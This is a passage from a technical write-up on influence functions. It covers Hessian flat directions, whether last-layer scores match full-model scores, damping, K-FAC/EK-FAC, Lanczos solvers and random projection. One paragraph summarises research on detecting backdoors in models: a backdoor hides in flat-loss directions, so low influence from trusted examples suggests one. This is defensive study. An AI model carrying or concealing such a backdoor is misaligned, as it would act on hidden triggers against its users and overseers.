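Large networks usually can't strictly meet the eigenvalue condition. For example, a network with a million parameters, 50,000 training examples and ten outputs has a Gauss-Newton Hessian with at least 500,000 zero eigenvalues. With damping $\delta$, each of these gives an inverse eigenvalue of $1/\delta$, the largest in the network. A last layer with 5,000 parameters can account for only a small fraction of them.

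However, the condition can fail badly because of these directions without affecting the approximation. Moving the parameters a small distance along one of them leaves the loss on every training example unchanged, so no training gradient has a component along it and it contributes nothing to any score. The directions that matter have low curvature and carry a good part of both gradients. The next section looks at how to find them in a network.

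### Equal rankings without equal values

Many applications need only the order of the scores. Someone who wants to inspect the 20 training examples with the most influence on an error doesn't care if every score is four times too small. In the two-parameter network with zero featurizer gradients, a misalignment of 10° and $k=100$, last-layer scores are 26% of the full ones for every training example, so the ranking is the same.

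Kounavis and colleagues use the same idea elsewhere in their paper, for a shortcut that calculates the Hessian from a sample of the training data. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which, for a given test example, the shortcut multiplies every training example's score by the same factor. The theorem doesn't cover last-layer scores, but a common positive factor would preserve their ranking too.

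The factor that converts last-layer scores to full scores can be negative. In the perfectly aligned example, the training example has a last-layer score of 100 and a full score of $-20$. A second training example with half the gradient, $(0.5,\;-6)$, has a last-layer score of 50 and a full score of $-10$. The factor is $-0.2$ for both examples, so the last-layer scores rank them in the reverse of their full-score order.

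The factor may also differ between test examples. This doesn't affect the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares rankings for each test example separately. It does affect scores summed over a test set, because test examples with a large factor count for more in the full-model total than in the last-layer total. It can also affect self-influence rankings, since each example serves as its own test example and can have its own factor.

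Adding the same constant to every score would also preserve the order, although it could change the signs. In a converged model without weight decay, the training gradients average to zero, so $r$ averages to zero over the training set, and so does the gap for any test example. A gap that was the same for all training examples would therefore have to be zero, so a constant shift can't explain why the rankings agree in such a model.

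More often the gap will vary between examples, and two examples will keep their order if their last-layer scores are far enough apart. Suppose three examples have last-layer scores of 100, 40 and 38, and the gaps are all between $-10$ and $+10$. The first example stays on top, but the other two could easily swap places. So a shortlist of the highest scores can be reliable even when the middle of the ranking is close to random, unless the top examples also have much larger gaps.

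A high rank correlation between the two scores can also be misleading. In a classifier with a single output, every gradient is the prediction error times the derivative of the output, so an example's error multiplies both its last-layer score and its full-model score. In a well-fitted model, most training examples have tiny errors and a few have large ones. Suppose example A has an error of 0.5 and example B an error of 0.001. Let the rest of the last-layer score be 2 for A and 6 for B, and the rest of the full-model score be 6 for A and 2 for B. Without the error, the last-layer method would rank B first and the full-model method would rank A first. With it, the last-layer scores are 1 and 0.006 and the full-model scores are 3 and 0.002, so both methods rank A first. Comparing the rankings among examples with similar errors removes most of this shared factor and shows more accurately how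 well the last layer can substitute for the whole network.

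## Finding out which parameters hold the dominant inverse-Hessian directions

In an ordinary classifier, the largest inverse-Hessian eigenvalues of the whole network usually belong to directions that contribute nothing to any influence score. Computing these eigenvalues and seeing which layer their eigenvectors lie in is therefore a nearly useless way to check the eigenvalue condition.

### Flat directions in the softmax layer

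A classifier's last layer computes one number per class, the dot product of that class's weights with the features $\phi$. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights adds $v^\top\phi$ to every number, and the probabilities stay the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. A ten-class last layer with 512 features and a bias has 513 independent directions of this kind, a tenth as many as it has parameters.

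The data contribute no curvature in these directions, so with a weight decay of 0.0005, each has a Hessian eigenvalue of exactly 0.0005 and an inverse eigenvalue of 2,000. No eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton Hessian plus weight decay can be below 0.0005, so these directions tie for the largest inverse eigenvalue in the network. Someone who sorted by eigenvalue would therefore conclude that the last layer holds dominant inverse-Hessian directions in every softmax classifier, even an untrained one.

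The gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is $(\hat p_c-y_c)\phi$, where $\hat p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its component along the shared shift is therefore proportional to

$$v^\top\phi\,\sum_c(\hat p_c-y_c)=0,$$

because the probabilities and the labels both sum to 1. This holds for training and test examples alike, so the 2,000 always multiplies zero.

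Rescaling a single ReLU unit in the last hidden layer, as in the previous section, gives a flat direction that causes the opposite mistake. The unit's incoming weights belong to the featurizer and its outgoing weights to the last layer. At a minimum with weight decay, the two weight vectors have the same length, since otherwise rescaling them would lower the penalty. The flat direction therefore lies half in the featurizer and half in the last layer. This looks like severe misalignment, but no example has a gradient component along that direction.

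### Flat directions from too many parameters

The featurizer usually has far more exactly flat directions than the last layer. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports a large concentration of Hessian eigenvalues at zero for VGG11, an image network with 28 million parameters trained on 50,000 examples. With ten classes, each example adds curvature in at most nine directions, so at most 450,000 of the Gauss-Newton Hessian's eigenvalues are nonzero and more than 98% are exactly zero.

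As the previous section noted, training gradients have no component along these directions. To prove it, suppose $q^\top Gq=0$ for some direction $q$. $G$ is an average of one matrix per training example, and none of these matrices has negative curvature, so each of them must have zero curvature along $q$. Let $w=J_iq$ be the change in example $i$'s outputs per unit of movement along $q$. With cross-entropy, the example's curvature is

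$$w^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(\hat p)-\hat p\hat p^\top\big)w,$$

which is the variance of the entries of $w$ under the predicted probabilities. It is zero only if all the outputs change by the same amount. The gradient component is $(\hat p-y)^\top w$, which is then zero too, for the same reason as in the softmax layer.

A test gradient can have a component along such a direction, because the argument covers only the examples in $G$. That component adds nothing to the influence score, since the training gradient's component along that direction is zero. *TLXML* (2025) applies influence functions to meta-learning and uses a pseudo-inverse that drops the flat directions. It points out that a model's position along them depends on its initialisation and training algorithm, as in the earlier example of cold and warm starts.

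The result doesn't extend to nearly flat directions. Suppose a two-class model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a mislabelled training example's label, and consider a direction that changes the difference between the two outputs by 1. The example's curvature along this direction is $0.001\times0.999$, or about 0.001, but its gradient component is 0.999 in size. A confident wrong prediction therefore adds a large gradient but almost no curvature. If few other examples add curvature along the direction, it stays nearly flat and can dominate the example's influence scores.

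It also doesn't extend to the exact Hessian. The part that the Gauss-Newton approximation discards can cancel the curvature of $G$ and produce a zero eigenvalue in a direction with large training gradients. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* traces the few very large eigenvalues to $G$ and the bulk of small ones to the discarded part. The flattest directions of the exact Hessian may therefore be quite different from those of $G$.

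### Contribution per direction

A better check ranks directions by how much they contribute to the score, using their terms in the sum from the first section. The table gives an invented example in which the curvature already includes a weight decay of 0.0005.

| Direction | Inverse eigenvalue | Test component | Training component | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax shift, in the last layer | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
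| Unused direction, in the featurizer | 2,000 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly flat, in the featurizer | 500 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Moderately flat, in the last layer | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Steep, across both | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

About two thirds of the score comes from a featurizer direction that ranks only third by eigenvalue. The steep direction contributes nearly as much as the moderately flat one, even though its inverse eigenvalue is 200 times smaller.

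Assigning a single eigenvector to a layer can be meaningless. The two directions at the top of the table have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, and a numerical solver may return one that lies half in each part of the network. Their combined contribution is the same whichever mixture the solver returns, so one should add up contributions over groups of equal or nearly equal eigenvalues before asking which layer they come from. Contributions with opposite signs can also cancel, so it helps to look at the sum of their absolute values as well as the score.

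Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain in these terms why influence scores can detect backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker's trigger switches on. They argue that it must use directions in which the loss on ordinary data is flat, because otherwise it would damage ordinary accuracy, and they confirmed this in a toy model. If one example's gradient lies entirely in the flat directions and another's entirely in the steep ones, every product in the sum is zero, so the influence between them is zero however large the inverse eigenvalues are. Low influence between an input and a set of trusted examples therefore suggests a backdoor. (In practice they estimated influence from random parameter changes instead of from the Hessian.)

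### Decomposing the last layer exactly

The last layer's own block is the easiest part of the Hessian to study, because the outputs are linear in its weights. The discarded part of the Hessian is therefore zero in this block, which equals

$$H_C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\operatorname{diag}(\hat p_i)-\hat p_i\hat p_i^\top\big)\otimes\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

plus any weight decay. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the left matrix by the whole right matrix. For ten classes and 512 features, $H_C$ has 5,130 rows and takes up about 105 megabytes in single precision, so an ordinary computer can find all its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features it would have about 4 trillion entries.

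The decomposition gives each direction's exact contribution to a last-layer score and separates the softmax directions from those that matter. It can't establish that the last layer dominates, because the smallest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is never larger than that of the last-layer block, so some direction in the full network is always at least as flat as the flattest one in the last layer. The block also omits the last layer's coupling with the featurizer.

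### Lanczos and Arnoldi iteration

For the full network, the standard tool is Lanczos iteration, which needs only Hessian-vector products. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) uses it on language models in the following form:

1. Start with a random vector of length 1.
2. Multiply it by the Hessian.
3. Subtract the components along all the earlier vectors, and rescale what is left to length 1.
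4. Repeat from step 2, perhaps 100 times.
5. Find the eigenvalues of the small matrix that describes how the Hessian acts on these vectors.

The eigenvalues of the small matrix approximate some of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and combining the vectors gives approximations of the corresponding eigenvectors. Arnoldi iteration is the same procedure for matrices that need not be symmetric.

Both methods find large eigenvalues quickly because each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. After ten multiplications, a component with eigenvalue 10 has grown by a factor of ten billion, while one with eigenvalue 0.1 has shrunk by the same factor. The iteration can in principle also find the smallest eigenvalues, but it needs more steps when neighbouring eigenvalues are close together relative to the whole range, and a large network has millions of eigenvalues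 crowded near zero.

Numerical error is another limit, because eigenvalues smaller than the error aren't reliable. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) computed Hessian-vector products from the difference between gradients at two nearby points. They report typical errors of about 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in language-model training. They applied the method to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, but ran only ten iterations, which is enough to roughly estimate the spread of the eigenvalues but not to find the flattest directions.

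Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, used Arnoldi iteration to compute influence from only the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Finding the top 200 took 15 hours for an image model with 300 million parameters. They call these eigenvalues "dominant", but each corresponds to one of the smallest eigenvalues of the inverse Hessian.

They also ran Arnoldi iteration on the inverse Hessian, which should find the flattest directions first, but it performed worse. Their analysis suggests that sampling noise may explain this. When the Hessian is estimated from small batches of data, the resulting error in an inverse-Hessian-vector product has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\lambda$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The same noise therefore produces an error with a standard deviation 10,000 times as large at an eigenvalue of 0.0001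 as at an eigenvalue of 1.

Lanczos and Arnoldi iteration are good for finding the steep directions and estimating how many eigenvalues are close to zero. Finding no flat featurizer directions after 100 iterations is not evidence that there are none.

### Measuring the gap directly

It is usually better to compute the full-model score for a few test examples than to compute the eigenvectors. Each test example requires solving for $s=(G+\delta I)^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ over all parameters and for $t=(G_C+\delta I)^{-1}g_{C,\text{test}}$ over the last layer, where $G_C$ is the last layer's block of $G$. Multiplying $s$ and $t$ by the corresponding gradients of a sample of training examples gives a full-model score and a last-layer score for each training example. With 20 test examples and 1,000 training examples, this takes 20 full solves and gives 20,000 pairs of scores.

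The results also show where the gap comes from. Split $s$ into its last-layer part $s_C$ and its featurizer part $s_F$. Then

$$\text{full-model influence}-\text{last-layer influence}=s_F^\top g_F+(s_C-t)^\top g_C.$$

The term $s_F^\top g_F$ is the direct contribution of the featurizer's gradients to the score, and $(s_C-t)^\top g_C$ is the change in the last layer's contribution when the featurizer can also move. In the perfectly aligned example of the previous section, with scores of 100 and $-20$, the first term is $-120$ and the second is zero. In the misaligned network with no featurizer gradients, the second term accounts for the whole gap.

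The comparison is reliable only if the solver is accurate. As in training, a solution can look converged and still be far off along a flat direction. Stopping the series-expansion solver early also adds damping, much as stopping training early does. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ adds damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$, which is 0.05 for 200 steps of size 0.1. Comparing such a solution with an exactly solved last-layer score would mix up the effects of the damping and the missing parameters.

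Wang and colleagues reduce this problem with a preconditioned method, ASTRA. It multiplies each step by an approximate inverse that takes little compute, so the solver moves further along flat directions. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. Without preconditioning, the steep directions converged early, and agreement with retraining kept rising as the solver converged along directions of lower curvature. A sensible check is to double the number of iterations and see whether the gap changes.

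### K-FAC and EK-FAC

ASTRA's approximate inverse is EK-FAC, which many people use on its own to compute influence in large models. EK-FAC builds on the older K-FAC method. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* derives both from the gradient of a single layer.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $Wa$ (a 1 appended to $a$ takes care of the bias). Let $d$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $Wa$, for a label drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $da^\top$, or $a\otimes d$ written as one long vector. The average outer product of these vectors with themselves, taken over all layers at once, is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. K-FAC simplifies it in two steps:

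1. Treat different layers as independent, which sets every entry of $G$ that links two layers to zero.
2. Within each layer, treat $a$ and $d$ as independent. The layer's block, the average of $aa^\top\otimes dd^\top$, then becomes $P\otimes D$, where $P$ is the average of $aa^\top$ and $D$ is the average of $dd^\top$.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a million rows, while $P$ and $D$ have about 1,000 each. If $V$ is a gradient shaped like the weight matrix, multiplying it by the inverse of the block means computing $D^{-1}VP^{-1}$.

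K-FAC's eigenvectors are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of $P$ and $D$, and its eigenvalues are the products of the corresponding eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the measured average squared gradient component along its eigenvector. This corrects the curvature along each direction but not any error in the directions themselves. Damping then adds a constant to every corrected eigenvalue.

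The first step makes both methods unsuitable for checking alignment. Without entries that link the layers, the eigenvectors can always lie within single layers, so the last layer looks perfectly aligned regardless of the real network. In the two-parameter network with a misalignment of 10°, $k=100$ and no featurizer gradients, the last layer's curvature is 3.98, the featurizer's is 97.0, and the coupling is 16.9 in magnitude. Setting the coupling to zero gives a full-model score of $1/3.98=0.25$, the same as the last-layer score, while the true full-model score is 0.97.

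Layer-by-layer methods can show how much each layer adds to the score when the layers don't interact. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* finds that influence is on average spread about evenly over the layers. This finding is a reason to doubt that the last layer is enough, but it covers only the models' multilayer perceptron layers and leaves out any effect of interactions between layers.

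EK-FAC can also approximate the full calculation poorly. On ResNet-9, a convolutional image network, Wang and colleagues reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging over several models, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. But ASTRA corrects all of EK-FAC's errors at once, and EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, so the improvement may not come only from accounting for the coupling between layers.

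### The cost of separating the layers

*Better Hessians Matter* measures each approximation separately, on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The networks had one to eight hidden layers and learned to classify 1,617 small images of handwritten digits. For each setting, the researchers drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 models on each, 5,000 in all. They then computed influence with five matrices, each simpler than the last: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian with the layers separated, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

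They measured a matrix's error by how far its inverse is from undoing the exact Hessian. For an approximation $\hat H$ and training gradients $v$, the error is the average of $\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v-v\rVert^2/\lVert v\rVert^2$. More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS. The table covers a network of depth 8 and width 16. Each cell lists the share of the total increase in error, then the share of the total fall in LDS.

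| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact to Gauss-Newton Hessian | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Separating the layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

After 1,000 epochs, separating the layers accounts for only 8% of the error but almost half of the fall in LDS. The error measure may explain part of this difference, because it multiplies by the exact Hessian, which shrinks mistakes in flat directions. For example, a mistake of 100 along a direction with curvature 0.001 counts as 0.1. The influence score doesn't multiply by the Hessian, so it doesn't shrink the mistake.

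The paper's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. The data support this for the error in most settings, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for at most 46% of the fall in LDS in every reported setting.

These percentages are shares of a total that shrinks with training, since the methods give similar results near convergence, so half of the fall in LDS at 1,000 epochs may be small. The researchers also used no damping and discarded every eigenvalue of magnitude below 0.0001, so the experiment leaves out the flattest directions. They didn't test other thresholds. The experiment also doesn't test last-layer influence, because the matrix with separated layers still includes a term for every layer.

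The paper also measures coupling directly, as the size of the cross-layer entries relative to the whole Gauss-Newton Hessian. This fraction rose strongly with depth and fell slightly during training. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) studies a similar ratio and cites reports that blocks are weakly coupled in small models trained with cross-entropy.

A small ratio isn't enough to justify a last-layer score, because the Hessian's size depends mostly on its steep directions, while its inverse depends mostly on the flat ones. In the two-parameter network with a misalignment of 1° and $k=10{,}000$, the cross-layer entries make up only 2.5% of the Hessian's size, but the last-layer score is a quarter of the full score.

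### Hessian spectra by layer

Most measurements on real networks are of the largest Hessian eigenvalues. In *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020) computed a separate spectrum for each layer of several image networks. Almost every layer had about as many unusually large eigenvalues as there were classes, and the middle layers' spectra most resembled that of the whole network. So steep directions also occur outside the last layer. Similar eigenvalues don't imply similar eigenvectors, though, and the comparison doesn't show which layers hold the flattest useful directions.

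They also found that most eigenvalues of the discarded part of the Hessian were close to zero, whereas *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* reports that this part is never negligible. Both findings could be right, because a contribution that is tiny next to the largest eigenvalues may still determine the smallest ones.

*Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) finds that Hessian eigenvectors computed for single layers can approximate those of the full network if only the largest eigenvalues matter. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) measures the size of the eigenvectors' entries in each layer of small ReLU networks. On a simple problem, the output layer had the largest entries and the lowest layer contributed less. These measurements are normalised by layer size, so a small output layer can rank first but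 still hold only a small part of an eigenvector.

The evidence on coupling in language models is recent and mixed. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then by the same vector with every entry outside one transformer layer set to zero, and compared the results within that layer. Without coupling, the results would be identical. In a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, they differed by 94% on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.31. In a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, the average difference was 121%, and the cosine similarity was close to zero except in the final transformer layer, where it was much higher.

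The DeepSeek result probably includes numerical noise. With exact products and a random vector, the other layers' contribution should be roughly perpendicular to the layer's own, which would keep the average difference below about 100% and the cosine similarity above zero. The Qwen result fits this pattern and is better evidence of strong coupling. Neither test isolates the output layer that a last-layer score would use, and a random vector mostly tests the steep directions.

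*Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Hessian eigenvalues of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters fall off roughly as a power law. The paper sets the Hessian's cross-layer entries to zero before computing the eigenvalues, so its results are not evidence about alignment. It also measures curvature with respect to the singular values of the weight matrices rather than the weights themselves. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* rescales the parameters so that each layer's contribution to the spectrum stays stable across model sizes. As with the ReLU rescaling in the previous section, the layer that appears to hold the flattest directions can depend on how the model is parameterized.

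None of these studies locates the low-curvature directions that contribute most to influence scores in a large network. For a particular model, a few accurate full-model solves are better evidence than any published spectrum.

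## Choosing the damping and deciding whether to keep low-curvature directions

Adding damping $\delta$ to each Hessian eigenvalue limits how much a flat direction can dominate a score, because no inverse eigenvalue can then exceed $1/\delta$. Without damping, eigenvalues of 0.0001 and 1 have inverses of 10,000 and 1. With a damping of 0.01, the inverses become about 99 and 0.99, so the ratio between them falls from 10,000 to 100. Directions with curvature far below the damping all get almost the same weight. For example, the damped inverse is about 100 for an eigenvalue of 0.000001 and 99 for 0.0001.

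### What damping does to the last-layer approximation

Multiplying every score by $\delta$ doesn't change the ranking, and it shows what happens as the damping grows:

$$\delta\,g_{\text{test}}^\top(G+\delta I)^{-1}g=\sum_i\frac{\delta}{\lambda_i+\delta}\,(q_i^\top g_{\text{test}})(q_i^\top g)\;\longrightarrow\;g_{\text{test}}^\top g.$$

The factor $\delta/(\lambda_i+\delta)$ is close to 1 for directions whose curvature $\lambda_i$ is well below the damping $\delta$, and close to 0 for directions whose curvature is well above it. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, point out that this is the reverse of principal component analysis, which keeps the top directions. The score becomes a plain gradient dot product only when the damping is far above the largest eigenvalue. They estimate that eigenvalue at about 5,600 for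 the language model Mistral 7B, so even a damping of 5 shrinks the highest-curvature direction about a thousandfold.

In the limit, the coupling between the last layer and the featurizer no longer matters. The last-layer score becomes $g_{C,\text{test}}^\top g_C$, and the full score adds $g_{F,\text{test}}^\top g_F$ to it. The last-layer score then tracks the full score only if it supplies most of the full dot product or, for rankings, a steady positive share of it.

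The table shows the last-layer score as a fraction of the full score in two networks with two parameters each. In both networks, the steep direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and the flat direction has an eigenvalue of 0.01. The flat direction lies wholly or mostly in the last layer.

| Damping | Perfect alignment, all gradient components 1 | 10° misalignment, no featurizer gradients |
|---|---|---|
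| 0 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Damping corrects the error from misalignment but increases the effect of the missing featurizer gradients, so a last-layer score that passes a check at one damping value can fail at another. Damping also affects the comparison by Dorseuil and colleagues, who needed a value of 10 on the full network. If most of that network's eigenvalues were well below 10, their full-network scores were close to gradient dot products.

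Very large damping usually reduces accuracy. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested influence scores for GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Plain dot products of projected gradients reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.058. LoGRA, which uses gradients projected to the same size but adds a damped Gauss-Newton approximation, reached 0.312.

### Hidden damping from stopping a solver early

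The series-expansion solver (LiSSA) approaches the inverse-Hessian-vector product in steps of size $\alpha$. If it starts from zero, then after $J$ steps it has multiplied the gradient component along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by

$$\frac{1-\big(1-\alpha(\lambda+\delta)\big)^J}{\lambda+\delta}.$$

In a steep direction, the power vanishes and leaves the correct weight, $1/(\lambda+\delta)$. In a very flat direction, the weight is only about $\alpha J$, whatever the curvature. The expression $1/(\lambda+\delta+1/(\alpha J))$ has the same two limits, which explains the hidden damping of $1/(\alpha J)$ mentioned in the previous section.

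With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 iterations, the hidden damping is 0.1. If there is no other damping, a direction with curvature 0.0001 gets a weight of about 10 instead of 10,000. The approximation is less accurate at intermediate curvatures, where the true weight can be up to 30% higher than the formula gives.

Running longer is expensive because the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. Klochkov and Liu derive settings from two properties of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, its largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues), which they estimate from Hessian-vector products:

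- The step size should be about $1/(\lambda_{\max}+\delta)$.
- The batch for each step should have at least about $2\operatorname{trace}(G)/\lambda_{\max}$ examples, or tokens for a language model.
- The number of steps should be about $2/(\alpha\delta)$.

With a damping of 5, this comes to roughly 150 steps for the image network ResNet-18 and 2,000 for Mistral 7B. After that many steps, the flattest directions have reached only 86% of their final weight. The number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping, so a damping of 0.01 would take about 67,000 steps for ResNet-18 and a million for Mistral. This is a good reason to use a preconditioned solver if the damping has to be small.

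The batch also has to be large enough, and averaging several noisy runs with smaller batches doesn't replace this. On ResNet-18, Klochkov and Liu found that a single run with batches of 100 images converged faster than the average of ten runs with batches of 10, which used the same amount of data. The requirement is easy to meet for language models, since Mistral needs about 200 tokens per step, less than one typical sequence.

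They also checked the solver against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) for 25 training images and 500 test images. The two agreed for some training images, and for others both were too close to zero to compare. For a third group, both were large but disagreed, probably because the change moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. Less damping lets the model move further, so it should make this failure more common.

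### The case for dropping flat directions

Schioppa and colleagues keep only the largest Hessian eigenvalues and give the remaining directions a weight of zero. They justify this partly with the noise result from the previous section, that errors in an estimated Hessian have an effect proportional to $1/\lambda$. They also prove that keeping $k$ eigenvalues changes the quadratic objective behind the influence formula by at most $\frac12|\lambda_{k+1}|\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\theta$ is the parameter displacement. Mistakes in flat directions therefore seem to matter less.

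That bound holds the displacement fixed, but displacements are largest in flat directions, so the bound is less reassuring than it looks. If an example's gradient component along a direction is $a$, the best displacement is $a/(n\lambda)$, and ignoring the direction leaves the objective $a^2/(2n^2\lambda)$ above its minimum. This gap grows as the curvature falls if $a$ is fixed, but it is the same in every direction if $a$ has its typical size of $\sqrt\lambda$.

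The experiments are stronger evidence, but they test a different use of influence functions, which is finding mislabelled examples. Schioppa and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the MNIST training images and tried to find the mislabelled ones by their self-influence. In a network with 3,000 parameters, keeping enough of the top eigenvalues worked better than using the exact Hessian. They attribute this to near-zero eigenvalues in the exact Hessian. The network had a weight decay of 0.005. If their Hessian included that penalty, the near-zero eigenvalues must come from negative curvature in the part that the Gauss-Newton Hessian discards. A damped Gauss-Newton Hessian might then have fixed the problem without dropping any directions, but they didn't compare truncation with damping.

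In a network with 800,000 parameters, curvature didn't help much. The table gives the average precision for finding mislabelled images, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | 10 directions | 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Top Hessian eigenvalues | 84.0 | 92.9 |
| Random directions, no curvature | 87.7 | 93.9 |
| Flattest directions, from the inverse Hessian | 91.9 | No better than the top eigenvalues |

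The flattest directions performed worse overall, but they did best when only ten directions were used. The directions identified as flattest may not actually have been the flattest, because Schioppa and colleagues approximated the inverse with 50 solver iterations. With the unit step size in their formula, this implicitly adds damping of 0.02, so all directions with curvature far below 0.02 look about equally flat.

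Truncation worked well for cleaning translation data. Schioppa and colleagues used ten eigenvalues to score 100 million noisy German-English sentence pairs by self-influence, then trained a new model on the 10% with the lowest scores. That model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, was 30.8, compared with 28.6 for selection by random directions and 17.8 for training on all the pairs. This result doesn't show that the truncated scores predict the effect of removing a particular sentence pair.

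### The case for keeping them

Wang and colleagues tested flat directions against retraining. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 6,144 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, and calculated influence with a damping of only 0.0001 so that flat directions could have a visible effect. The experiment went as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the EK-FAC approximation to the Gauss-Newton Hessian.
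2. Form five nested sets of directions, with eigenvalues above 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001.
3. Run ASTRA (their preconditioned solver) and the plain series-expansion solver.
4. At each stage of the solve, project the solution onto each of the five sets and measure the LDS of the resulting scores.

Scores that used only the steeper directions had a clearly lower LDS, and adding flatter directions raised it. The plain solver converges slowly along flat directions, as the previous section describes, but ASTRA had this problem much less.

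This is good evidence that directions with eigenvalues between 0.00001 and 0.1 carry information about retraining, but not that even flatter directions help. The eigenvectors also came from EK-FAC, which ignores coupling between layers, so the sets only approximate the network's true high-curvature and low-curvature directions.

Wang and colleagues' main results support accurate solving more generally. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all of their seven settings, which included small regression networks, image classifiers and a fine-tuned GPT-2. Both methods used a damping of 0.014 on ResNet-9, so damping can't explain the large improvement described in the previous section. But ASTRA also corrects EK-FAC's errors in steep directions, so only the projection experiment isolates the effect of the flat ones.

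Li and colleagues compromise between truncation and a full solve by computing only the top eigenvalues and giving every other direction the weight $1/\delta$ instead of zero. The next table compares the options for three directions, using a damping of 0.01 where damping applies and counting only the steepest direction as a top one.

| Method | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
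| Exact inverse | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Damped inverse | 0.99 | 50 | 99 |
| Top eigenvalues only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top eigenvalues, $1/\delta$ elsewhere | 0.99 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is almost the same as the damped inverse for very flat directions, and at most twice as large for a direction whose curvature equals the damping. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that this method approached the LDS of the full damped calculation with far fewer eigenvalues than dimensions. In their largest setting, with up to about 147,000 dimensions per layer, keeping 4,096 eigenvalues gave an LDS of 0.35 and keeping 16,384 gave 0.39. So it seems safe to approximate the curvature of flat directions, as long as the score still includes them.

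### When random projection preserves influence

Many large-scale methods multiply every gradient by a random matrix $P$ with $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than the number of parameters. They then compute

$$(Pg_{\text{test}})^\top(PGP^\top+\delta I)^{-1}(Pg).$$

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, show that approximately preserving distances, the usual justification for random projections, isn't enough for influence functions, because influence depends on a matrix inverse.

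Without damping, the projection preserves all scores exactly if it doesn't send any direction of nonzero curvature to zero. This requires $m$ to be at least the rank of $G$ (the number of nonzero eigenvalues). With fewer rows, the projection sends at least one such direction to zero. An example whose gradient lies along that direction then has a projected self-influence of zero, even though its true self-influence is positive and possibly very large. The rank can reach 450,000 for a network like VGG11 in the previous section, so exact preservation is rarely practical.

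With damping, the required size depends instead on the effective dimension,

$$d_\delta=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\delta},$$

which is also $n$ times the average leverage in a linear regression with weight decay $\delta$. A direction far above the damping adds about 1 to it and a direction far below adds almost nothing. Take an invented network with 100 eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.0001. Its rank is 10,100. Its effective dimension is about 5,100 with a damping of 0.0001 but only 198 with a damping of 0.01.

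Hu and colleagues prove that if $m$ is at least a constant times $d_\delta/\varepsilon^2$ (plus a term for the probability of failure), the error in the score is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{I_0(g_{\text{test}})\,I_0(g)}$$

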